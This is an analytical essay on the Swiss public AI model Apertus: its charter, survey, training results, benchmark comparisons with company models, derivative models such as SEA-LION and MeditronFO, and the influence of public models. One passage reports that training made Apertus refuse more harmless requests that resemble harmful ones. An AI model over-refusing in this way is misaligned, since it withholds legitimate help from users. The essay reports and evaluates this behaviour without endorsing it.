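The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88 percent of whom passed an attention check. Respondents read each article and rated how far AI chatbots should follow it, from "always" to "definitely not". On average, 97.3 percent of those who took a position agreed, or 90.8 percent when neutral answers are counted.

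These results support the claim that Swiss residents accept the charter, but they are weak evidence that the charter is distinctively Swiss. Few people anywhere would oppose accuracy or preventing harm, and the team surveyed no other country. The question gave ChatGPT as its example of a chatbot, so respondents were approving rules for chatbots in general.

In a second task, people ranked the articles by importance. The article on facts and reasoning came first by a wide margin, and those on human control and preventing harm also ranked high. The articles on collective decisions and long-term thinking were among the lowest. Swiss residents in this small sample cared most about the principles that Apertus shares with company models.

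Residents also judged only the rules. They did not compare answers from Apertus with answers from other models, so we can't tell from the survey whether they would notice a difference.

### What charter training changed in version 1.5

The July 2026 release renamed the document the Apertus Charter, and Public AI announced that the new models follow it more closely. Xu and colleagues scored charter alignment after each stage of training, with thinking mode off:

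| Training so far | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| + reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 34.3 | 50.9 |
| + general preference training | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| + charter training | 66.7 | not in the release |

The model that skipped charter training had the higher final score. In the 8-billion-parameter model, two thirds of the total gain came from general preference training, in which a Qwen model rated answers for helpfulness without referring to the charter. The larger model was also trained on ratings for truthfulness, honesty and following instructions.

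One explanation is that most of the charter describes good answers of any kind, so a model that becomes more helpful and careful also complies more with the charter. The charter stage raised the small model's charter score by 9.9 points and its score on AlpacaEval, a general test of chat quality, by 10.0, which fits this explanation. Testing company models on the charter would help test it further. If Llama or Gemma also scored around 70, a high score would be little evidence of Swiss values. Xu and colleagues' main comparison with other makers' models does not include this test.

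In the charter stage, Apertus answers a prompt, and Qwen3.6-27B, given the charter, writes comments on how to improve the answer. Adding these comments to the prompt changes the probability Apertus assigns to each word of its original answer. Training then moves Apertus toward assigning those new probabilities without the comments.

The team trained the model on 8,354 English prompts, all about safety. It had also tried broader collections, including PRISM, which gathers conversations about values and controversial topics, but the safety prompts raised alignment most. The training therefore focused on preventing harm, where the charter overlaps most with company policies, and probably did little for consensus or local decision-making.

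The team also had to trade charter alignment against ability. With Apertus's critiques of its own answers, the win rate on charter alignment was 73.2 percent, compared with 67.4 percent with Qwen's critiques. But self-critique lowered mathematics results by about 3 percent, so the team chose Qwen. The team left charter training out of the 70-billion-parameter release because it had lowered mathematics results there as well. After the release, the team traced that drop to a mismatch between the setups of two training stages. With the mismatch fixed, charter training raised alignment by only 2.4 percent.

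Preference and charter training also made both models more cautious, and they now refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This is in some tension with Article 8, which warns against paternalism.

### Comparisons with company models

Safety tests offer one way to compare public and company models on the moral question of which requests to refuse. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran HarmBench, which covers requests for help with things like weapons, harassment and cybercrime, and BBQ, a set of questions designed to draw out social stereotypes. The HarmBench figures in the table show how often each model complied with harmful requests made directly, without tricks. A higher BBQ score means less bias.

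| Model | Maker | Harmful requests (%) | BBQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi state | 2.8 | 57.7 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | EU-funded project | 5.3 | 66.3 |
| Olmo 2 32B | Ai2 | 9.7 | 76.6 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | 10.3 | 67.4 |
| Teuken 7B | German research project | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 13.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 24.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 29.1 | 74.5 |

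The models clearly behave differently, but the differences don't follow from who made them. The most and least cautious models in the table are both public. Four of the five public models refused direct requests more often than any of the company models, but this advantage didn't hold when the test included well-known tricks for getting round refusals. In that test, Apertus went along with 36 percent of requests and Qwen2.5-72B with 10 percent. The Apertus team had decided not to pursue resistance to such tricks, because anyone can remove safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

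Refusal rates are also a poor measure of values. A low rate may reflect a considered view of what is harmful, or just more safety training. BBQ has a similar problem, since a model can lose points by misreading a question. Apertus 1.5 70B's BBQ score rose from 65.7 to 80.5 during training, without the charter stage.

Cultural tests mostly measure knowledge. The Apertus team built SwitzerlandQA from citizenship exams and official cantonal material, with 9,167 questions in each of five languages on subjects such as history, politics and insurance. Apertus 1.5 70B answered 69.8 percent correctly. Three company models of similar or smaller size scored higher: Gemma 4 31B (77.8), Qwen3.5 27B (74.3) and Llama 3.3 70B (74.2). The same three scored 5 to 10 points above Apertus on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge across cultures. These results remove one reason to expect that Apertus represents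 Swiss people better by default, although a model can be accurate about a country's customs without reflecting its people's opinions.

A direct test would put the same questions to a national survey sample, a national model and several frontier models, and measure how far each model's answers are from the public's. It would have to cover contested issues, such as immigration or the limits of state power, and repeat each question many times because a model's answers vary. No such test of Apertus appears to exist, so the claim that it matches Swiss views better than ChatGPT does is still unproven.

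Swissinfo reporters informally tested Apertus for stereotypes in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*. They asked it to imagine someone who works in engineering, is single and plays video games, and it described a 30-year-old man from Zurich. For a cleaner with three children who loves to cook, it described a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez. The model's charter has a rule against reinforcing harmful stereotypes, but the rule did not fully prevent them.

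The reporters also compared Apertus with ChatGPT. ChatGPT described women and gay and bisexual people with emotional words such as "empathetic", and men with words about competence, such as "rational". Apertus gave similar answers, differing mostly by adding a disclaimer that every person is unique and that it is important to avoid generalizations.

Swissinfo published only a few answers, too few to show how often Apertus produces such stereotypes or whether it does so more or less than ChatGPT. But the result is plausible given what Bettina Messmer, one of the main developers, said about the model. She said that the team had filtered the data before training and had not corrected the outputs afterwards, and that the first version did not specifically address gender inclusivity.

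### How alike models' answers are

Models from different makers may resemble each other more than their makers intend. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked a chatbot. Each model answered every request 50 times. The study converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and measured how close the embeddings were.

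Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 71 to 82 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for randomly paired answers to different requests. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was nearly as similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o (81 percent) as to a Qwen model, also from China (82 percent). When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases.

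That comparison exaggerates the effect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other. Two human copywriters describing the same slim phone case would also use many of the same words. They conclude that this explains much of the measured similarity, but not all of it. They also reject the study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to fall into two groups, and find that prompting models differently reliably makes their answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

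The study is better evidence that models share a style than that they share moral views. Two models can write nearly identical slogans and disagree about assisted dying, or give the same advice in different words. A shared style makes shared values more likely, but neither result settles whether models share them.

### Where the sameness comes from

Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' answers as possible causes, but they could not test either because companies keep their data secret. Apertus's published data show that both contribute.

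Like other large models, Apertus learned mostly from the web, where some groups and opinions are far more common than others. If most web pages that mention cleaners describe women, a model trained to predict text will learn that association no matter who trains it. The Apertus team removed pages from sites that had blocked AI crawlers, whatever opinions those pages contained. A larger share of non-English text gives Apertus more exposure to other cultures, but this was not enough to prevent the stereotypes Swissinfo found.

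The second route is synthetic data, meaning text that an AI model wrote. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a job to care for a sick parent. The answer has to put some things first, perhaps duty to family, career or the person's own health. A model that learns to imitate thousands of such answers from a teacher model also picks up the teacher's priorities, even if nobody wrote them down as rules. It also learns what the teacher refuses, which topics the teacher treats as controversial and how often the teacher recommends professional help.

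Apertus 1.0 was trained on output from many such models. About 299,000 of its training examples, or 7 percent, came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. Another 47,000 were chat and safety examples from an Nvidia collection. The team deleted examples that mentioned names such as OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to keep Apertus from copying their style. This removes the most obvious traces, but answers that don't name a company can still reflect its priorities.

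Preference training can pass values on in two more ways. First, a judge can only choose among the answers it receives, so if every candidate treats an issue the same way, no charter can select a different approach. The team reduced this problem by having the models play a wide range of people, but a company's model still generated how those people talk. For the larger version 1.5 model, the candidate answers came from a pool of 24 models, which reduces dependence on any one of them but may pull Apertus toward their average. Second, the judge has to interpret general phrases such as "principled neutrality". Qwen models were the judges for both versions of Apertus, so Alibaba's training may have influenced how Apertus learned a Swiss charter. Nobody has measured how large this influence is.

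Public projects also borrow from each other. Most of the preference-training prompts for both versions of Apertus came from Ai2, and those prompts partly determine which situations the models are trained on.

The third route is the base model, because a group that adapts a company's model starts with everything that model learned in the company's training. One example is Bielik, a model made by SpeakLeash, an open Polish collaboration. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reports that SpeakLeash describes version 3 as a fine-tuned version of a model from the French company Mistral. The added data include Polish and EU legal and administrative texts and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. These data should improve the model's Polish and its knowledge of Polish institutions, but there is no particular reason for them to change its views on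 privacy or religion.

The Swiss team avoided this route by training from scratch, partly for ethical reasons. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a framework to help governments choose between buying and building, the team wanted a foundation that respected data owners' rights. Training from scratch gave the team control over the first stage of training, but company models still influenced the later stages.

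### Changing the values

Defenders of open models can reply that default behavior matters less than the ability to change it. Anyone can read the Apertus charter, search the training data for the source of a stereotype, replace the charter and retrain the model. Users of a closed model can write their own instructions, but they can't inspect or redo its training.

The reply is right about the cost. Charter training for the 8-billion-parameter model took 256 GPU-hours (two hours on 128 GPUs), whereas pretraining the original 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million. At roughly $2.40 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Public AI's hosting bill for the first Apertus launch, a city or church could repeat the charter stage for about $600 in computing time. It would probably spend much more on the people needed to run the training and agree on a text.

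There is little evidence so far that outsiders rewrite these models' principles. Swissinfo reports more than a hundred derivatives of Apertus, but the examples it describes are adaptations for Southeast Asian languages and for medicine. AI Singapore wanted to inspect the training data, which makes use of the model's openness but doesn't change its principles.

Download counts also suggest that training Apertus on a new charter is rare. The natural starting point is the version of Apertus 1.5 8B from just before charter training. Swiss AI's Hugging Face page showed 9 downloads of it in October 2026, compared with 699,000 for the finished model. The preference data had 268 downloads, and the base model, which a group could train from an earlier stage, had 706. These counts can't rule out such work, because a serious project needs only one download.

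The Apertus team itself is the clearest example of anyone inspecting and changing a model's values. It redesigned its charter training for version 1.5 and published what went wrong. Outsiders have mostly examined the documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* graded the training data summaries that EU law requires, and Apertus scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness.

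In SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the ethicist Ning Wang argues that transparency can expose the assumptions behind a model's filtering and alignment but can't settle disagreements about them. Settling them takes institutions in which people can decide what the model should do. The Swiss AI Initiative has said it plans to open the charter to revision by other institutions and the public. This could give Apertus values that its users helped choose, if later training made the model follow them.

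## Whether a little-used model can affect the values people meet

A person's value environment is the mix of values expressed in the AI answers they receive. A public model can change it directly, by answering questions, or indirectly, by changing what other developers do. The direct effect is simple to calculate and, worldwide, very small.

### The direct effect

Suppose researchers count how often AI answers take one side of a political choice, such as preferring local solutions to central ones. Let s be the public model's share of all answers, P the percentage of its answers that take that side, and C the percentage among the answers its users would otherwise have received. Then

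change in the average = s × (P − C)

P and C both lie between 0 and 100 percent, so the change can't be larger than s. A model with a 0.1 percent share would move the average by only 0.1 percentage points, even if it always took the opposite side from every other model.

A realistic difference would have less effect. If company models preferred the local solution in 40 percent of answers and the public model in 60 percent, a 0.1 percent share for the public model would move the average by 0.02 percentage points, or 2 answers in 10,000. The Public AI Inference Utility, the chat service that hosts Apertus, probably has less than 0.006 percent as many weekly users as ChatGPT. At that share, the change would be about one answer in 80,000. These figures are illustrations, because nobody seems to have measured how far Apertus's answers on contested questions differ from those of company models.

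Public models' share of all answers or tokens may understate their share of those that involve values. More than half of OpenRouter's tokens went to programming by late 2025, and a request to fix a bug seldom involves moral choices. But even if nobody used public models for programming, excluding it would only about double their share.

### Where use is concentrated

A model that barely changes the world average can still have a large local effect. If a public model has 0.1 percent of the world's AI use, and all of it is in a country with 1 percent of that use, the model's share there is 10 percent. The 20-point difference from the example above would then move the national average by 2 points, a hundred times the effect on the world average. In an office that uses no other model, it would move the average by the full 20 points.

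The migration office in the Swiss canton of Ticino may be close to this last case, since Apertus translates its confidential documents. But translation leaves less room for a model's own values than advice does, because the original text fixes most of the content and the model mainly chooses between more and less neutral words.

Journalists at Bajour, a Basel news outlet, use Apertus to prepare political news, so the model can affect readers who never use it and aren't counted in usage figures. But editors decide what to print, which removes some of the model's influence. Apertus seems to work best where a trained person checks its output, which is also where its values are least likely to reach anyone unchanged.

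A general chatbot would have fewer such checks. Alpha Chat is an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus. EPFL describes it as a first step in Current AI's plan to mobilize $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to company AI. If a large share of one country or language group used a service like this, it could change the values those people encounter while barely affecting the world average.

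### Methods and data that others reuse

A public team can also reach people through companies, if it publishes a method that they adopt. The best-documented case is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named and described in November 2024. A program checks each answer, and Ai2's team set the reward by a simple rule:

reward = 10 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise

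Training also penalized the model more the further it moved from its starting point. Half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems, and half were instructions that a program could check. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on school mathematics and from 64.4 to 64.8 on average over all tests.

The name spread quickly. A year later, Willison (2025) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describing RLVR as the new major stage in training language models. Nvidia also adopted the term. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in many environments as the model's main reinforcement learning stage, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends it to office work, web search, safety and chat.

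It is much less clear that Ai2 caused companies to train this way. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that others had already used such checks for mathematics. Willison credits OpenAI's o1, released two months before Tülu 3, with starting the shift. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company's first major reasoning model, uses the term "rule-based rewards" and credits a DeepSeek employee, Junxiao Song, with introducing them for mathematics. It has no entry for Lambert in its reference list. Nvidia took its name for this kind of training from Ai2, but its Ultra model uses a version of GRPO, the training algorithm DeepSeek published in February 2024, nine months before Tülu 3.

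Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the Tülu 3 stage as now seen as a precursor to models such as DeepSeek-R1. Tülu 3 was published first, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek learned from Ai2. Companies would probably have adopted the method without Tülu 3, under another name. Ai2's more distinctive contribution was a complete public recipe with data and code. When it came out, no developer had published the later training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on users' votes.

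Even if Ai2 deserved all the credit for RLVR, the method would be a poor example of values spreading. A program that checks a sum doesn't encode views on privacy or family duty. A company that uses the method for safety writes its own checks, so Nvidia's version reflects Nvidia's idea of safe behavior.

Training data is more likely to carry values because it contains whole answers. The clearest reuse of Ai2's data is by other public projects. Most of the preference-training prompts for Apertus came from Ai2, and a medical project at EPFL mixes Tülu examples into its training so that models keep their general skills. These projects have few users. Companies may also have used Ai2's data, but outsiders can't check this when a company keeps its training data secret.

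Users of popular models also post the models' answers online, where they can end up in other models' training data. DeepSeek reports that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that its model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. A little-used model has fewer users to post its answers, so other models have far less of its text to learn from.

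Public models could affect people more through the research done on them than through the text they generate. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several studies that needed a fully open model. In one, researchers used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate versions to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make progress look greater than it is. Another examined demographic bias in clinical uses. If a company corrected its own model after reading such a study, people who had never heard of Olmo would benefit. The finding would have to hold for the company's model too, and Ai2 gives no example of a company making such a correction.

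### Models that others build on Apertus

Derivatives can extend a public model's reach if they keep its values and attract users. The SEA-LION project is a useful test because AI Singapore has built versions on several models.

| SEA-LION version | Starting model | Maker of the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest versions | None (trained from scratch) | AI Singapore |
| v4, 27B | Gemma 3 | Google |
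| v4, 32B | Qwen3 | Alibaba |
| v4, 8B | Apertus 1.0 | Swiss AI Initiative |
| v4.5, 27B | Qwen3.6 | Alibaba |
| v4.8, 30B and 120B | Nemotron 3 | Nvidia |

AI Singapore started from the finished 8-billion-parameter Apertus, which had already been trained on the Swiss AI Charter. It then trained the model further in English and Southeast Asian languages and published the data. The new training may have overwritten the charter's influence, or some of it may have survived. Scoring both models against the charter would show which happened, but the project's main tests measure skills in the region's languages and knowledge of its cultures.

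Few people seem to use the Apertus version. On AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page in August 2026, the Apertus models had 472 recent downloads, or about 6 percent of the total, compared with 2,324 for those built on Gemma and 4,815 for those built on Qwen. Size doesn't explain the difference, because an 8-billion-parameter Qwen version, which can also process images, had ten times as many downloads as its Apertus counterpart.

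AI Singapore also didn't stay with Apertus. It went back to an Alibaba model for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The larger one scored 63.4 on AI Singapore's regional tests, up from 49.3 for the Nvidia model it started from. Its continued pretraining took 32 GPUs for 187 hours, or about 6,000 GPU-hours, a thousandth of what Apertus needed to pretrain from scratch. A public agency that mainly wants good results in Burmese or Tamil has little reason to pay for its own base model.

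Anyone who adapts a company's model inherits the company's choices about which languages to favor. The smaller Nemotron model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. Khmer speakers can therefore fit much less text into one request, and services that charge by the token cost them more. AI Singapore kept the tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing other parts of the model.

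MeditronFO, a set of medical models from EPFL, is the other prominent derivative of Apertus. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) trained several public models and Google's Gemma on the same medical examples. Each score below is an average across four medical question sets and HealthBench, a test of open-ended answers.

| Starting model | Before medical training | After medical training |
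|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 47.2 | 53.8 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 51.5 | 53.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 50.7 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.6 | 58.6 |

Apertus gained the most of these four, but Gemma scored higher before training than every public model did after it. Google's medical model, MedGemma 27B, scored 60.7. A hospital would need a reason other than test scores to choose the Apertus version, such as being able to inspect all the data.

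This project is the clearest example of people changing a derivative model's priorities. Four physicians reviewed the instructions for generating medical questions and answers. They changed the rules on "outdated" treatments so that the data would keep those still standard where resources are scarce, and they removed phrasing that was too centered on the United States. These choices affect what a model presents as good care for a patient in a poor country.

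However, they entered through the medical data, which also trained Gemma, rather than through Apertus. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote about 64 percent of the examples, while the physicians checked only three question-and-answer pairs per template. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues warn that relying on one teacher model introduces its style and reasoning biases. They also found their automated judge was worse than clinicians at telling answers apart on harmlessness and fairness, so it could easily miss a change in values.

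### An example to hold companies to

Even a little-used public model can show that a practice is possible. A regulator or large buyer can then demand that practice from companies, which may comply to keep selling.

Openness is the easiest practice to compare. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched an index of how much developers disclose about their models, Ai2's Olmo scored highest, at 89. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67. OpenAI made the weights of its GPT-OSS models downloadable but disclosed little else about them. A buyer could set a minimum score and point to Olmo as proof that a developer can reach it.

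Nvidia may be open for commercial reasons rather than because of public examples. It sells chips to people who train models, so it benefits when more people can train them. Artificial Analysis doesn't name any company that disclosed more because of Olmo, or any buyer that refused a model because of a low score.

A model can have this kind of influence even when it is far behind the frontier, because a regulator needs to know only how much one practice reduces a model's ability. Fan and colleagues found almost no loss in general ability when they trained a small model without the sites that had opted out. If a company argued that Apertus is two years behind because it respects website owners' wishes, a regulator could cite this result. Larger experiments with the same result would make the company's argument even harder to defend.

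A public example is less likely to change the values themselves. Companies already publish principles for their models, and the Apertus team borrowed Anthropic's method of training a model on a charter. The newer practices are publishing a charter score after each stage of training and asking residents whether they accept the rules. A government could require a company to do both without requiring it to adopt Swiss positions on consensus or local decisions. Companies might then consult more people, which could later change their principles, but that would be slow and uncertain.

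### The threat to leave

Customers who can leave have some power over a company even if they stay. This is the main argument for an AI public option in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). Public institutions would build and run models under democratic control, setting a baseline that companies have to match or beat. Sanders and Schneier prefer this to Senator Sanders's plan for the US government to take half the stock of the leading AI companies. They argue that the government, as a shareholder, would profit from rising share prices and so have a reason to weaken the rules on these companies.

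The threat works only if the alternative is good enough. Suppose frontier models first managed a task at time t, and the public model is L months behind. Then

earliest date to switch = t + L

With a lag of 21 months, a customer can switch to the public model for a task that frontier models managed three years ago, but not for one that became possible only last year. The longest lag at which the threat to switch remains credible therefore depends on the task. It can be several years for translation or drafting, where an older standard is often sufficient, but even a year may be too long for agentic work.

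*Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) estimates that Apertus is roughly one to two years behind the frontier and calls it more than adequate for the vast majority of applications. That seems reasonable for simple text work, but it is too optimistic for long programming tasks. The lag also grows between releases, and Apertus 1.0 was nearly three years behind by the time its update came out.

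Low prices don't seem to make up for weaker performance. When Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter, those priced 10 percent lower had, on average, only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. On that trend, a model at half the price would have 3 to 5 percent more use. This comparison across models can't show what would happen if one company cut its price, but it suggests that a free public chatbot wouldn't take many customers from a better one that charges.

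Company-made open-weight models already create most of the threat that customers will leave closed models. A customer who dislikes a closed model's values can switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the frontier in December 2026, and train it further. Apertus adds to that threat only for customers whose objections apply to both closed and company-made open-weight models, such as secret training data or dependence on a foreign company. Those customers include some governments, whose contracts can be large. But Sanders and Schneier call Apertus a nascent project that suggests how public institutions could put pressure on companies, and they don't name a company that has changed its behavior because of it.

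### If companies stop releasing weights

A public model could also serve as insurance. Universities and governments can build on Qwen, Gemma or Nemotron, but they depend on Alibaba, Google and Nvidia to keep publishing new versions. If those companies stopped, public developers would still have the staff, data and code to train open models.

Companies were still making models available in late 2026. Amazon's Ergo was available, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, though 11 days after the launch and with weakened cyber skills. A delay or a weakened skill is much less of a problem for other developers than a complete stop to releases would be.

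The insurance would also pay out slowly, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Suppose all companies had stopped in December 2026, when the best open-weight model was about 3 months behind, and public models stayed 21 months behind. Then

time until public models catch up with the last company release = 21 − 3 = 18 months

For a year and a half, most users would do better with the old company model. After that, the public models would be the best open models available, and their values would matter to everyone who needed to run a model privately.

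However, public models might fall more than 21 months behind the frontier. The Apertus team uses Qwen models as judges, and the MeditronFO team used an OpenAI model to write most of its examples. Without newer versions of such models, public developers would probably fall further behind, and the wait would be longer than 18 months. Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative could reduce this risk by training their own judges and teachers while they still have good open-weight models to compare them with.

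AI Singapore has handled the same risk differently. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) describes one of the times it switched suppliers. Being able to switch protects it if one company withdraws, but not if all of them do.

### The case for many small centers

The general theory behind this kind of influence comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities govern shared resources and public services. Ostrom called an arrangement polycentric when several centers make rules independently within shared limits. In the 1970s, Ostrom and colleagues compared police departments in American cities and found that small departments often served residents at least as well as large ones, while services such as crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale.

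For AI, this suggests that many institutions could share the expensive work of training a base model while still deciding how models should answer. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Joshua Tan, who leads work on the Public AI Inference Utility, told Sanders and Schneier (2026) that most countries lack the capacity or interest to build a large model of their own. They could still adapt a shared one and write their own charters.

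On this view, a small center is valuable because others can learn from it. Few people are affected if the Swiss charter works badly, and developers with more users can copy it if it works well. If one set of rules dominated, its flaws would affect many people, and developers would have no chance to compare it with alternatives.

In *The Public Option* (2019), the legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott argue that a government service can widen access and put competitive pressure on private providers without replacing them. People who can borrow a book from a public library, for example, can still buy one. A public AI service would need to be open to everyone and good enough for ordinary tasks, but it wouldn't need most of the market.

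In a farewell post in Interconnects, Lambert argues from experience that Ai2's work was influential although its models were far from the frontier, even compared with others of the same size. Lambert describes the best of that work as research infrastructure, and says that students learn on open models, researchers use them to answer questions Ai2 could never get to, and open research supplies the terms people use to discuss AI. The spread of the term RLVR supports the last point. Lambert helped build these models and has an interest in presenting them as important. Still, a count of users wouldn't capture any of these effects, so low usage doesn't refute the argument.

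### The case that they stay peripheral

The first opposing argument is cost. Sanders and Schneier estimate that all the computing for Apertus 1.0, including experiments, would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, or 50 to 140 times as much. A public developer that publishes everything it knows may still be unable to train or serve a model on that scale.

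David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West have developed this into a broader criticism of open AI. *Open (For Business)* (2023) argues that "open" is often more of an aspiration or marketing term than a technical description. *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) adds that people wrongly carry over ideas about openness from free software. A programmer can change and run most free software on a laptop, but a large model requires expensive chips, data and many specialists. Openness alone therefore leaves power with the companies that control these resources.

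Openness can also help those companies. Ai2 published a detailed recipe for RLVR, and Nvidia used a method of the same name on a far larger scale to train its Nemotron 3 models. AI Singapore then built its newest models on Nemotron 3 instead of Apertus. Nvidia may well have trained these models just as well without Ai2's work, but the case shows how a company can benefit more from public research than a public developer does.

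Much of this criticism is aimed at companies that call their models open while keeping the data secret. That part doesn't apply to Apertus or Olmo, but the point about resources does.

The two positions disagree partly because they mean different things by influence. Methods, technical terms and standards of disclosure can spread from a model with hardly any users, and the case for small centers is convincing for these. But people meet a model's values only in the answers they receive. For a public model's values to reach many people, the model or a derivative has to attract users, or a company with many users has to change its own model. The argument that little-used models are peripheral would be much weaker if a company had adopted a principle from a public charter and its model's answers had changed as a result. Neither Tülu 3 nor SEA-LION is an example of this.

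### Whether a dependent center governs itself

The other disagreement is about whether the maker of a public model counts as a separate center, since almost every public model depends on someone else for chips or money. Ostrom's centers were never self-sufficient either. A town that pays a larger authority for laboratory work still decides how to police its own streets. A more useful test is whether a supplier or funder can block or change a decision about how the model answers.

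By this test, the Apertus team governs itself to a considerable degree. It trains its models on Nvidia chips in a Swiss public computing center, but Nvidia has no say over the charter. The team uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models to interpret the charter during training, which gives Alibaba more influence than Nvidia over the models' values, though not by design. The team could replace the Qwen model, but this would take effort and might reduce quality.

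AI Singapore has less control. It chooses its languages and its later training data, but Google, Alibaba or Nvidia has already made the decisions about the base model, often without disclosing the data. Google also supplied computing infrastructure and training support for the Gemma version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* page, and TechNode reports that Alibaba Cloud gave technical support for the Qwen version. Ai2 is in between, because it trains its own base models but relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power, according to Sanders and Schneier.

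A model can be independent of companies without being democratic. Sanders and Schneier report that the Apertus project is largely separate from Swiss political institutions by design, because its scientists don't want to give up control over decisions. This arrangement may be enough for a theory of many centers, since scientists can form a center too, but it isn't enough for a public option under democratic control unless the team carries out its plan to let the public help revise the charter.

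Money matters most when a team wants to train its next model. A funder with no say over the charter can still refuse to pay for another version, and Nvidia's prices affect how large a computer the next grant can buy. The Swiss team can choose the values for Apertus 1.5, and nobody can take back the published weights, but an Apertus 3 would also depend on its funders.
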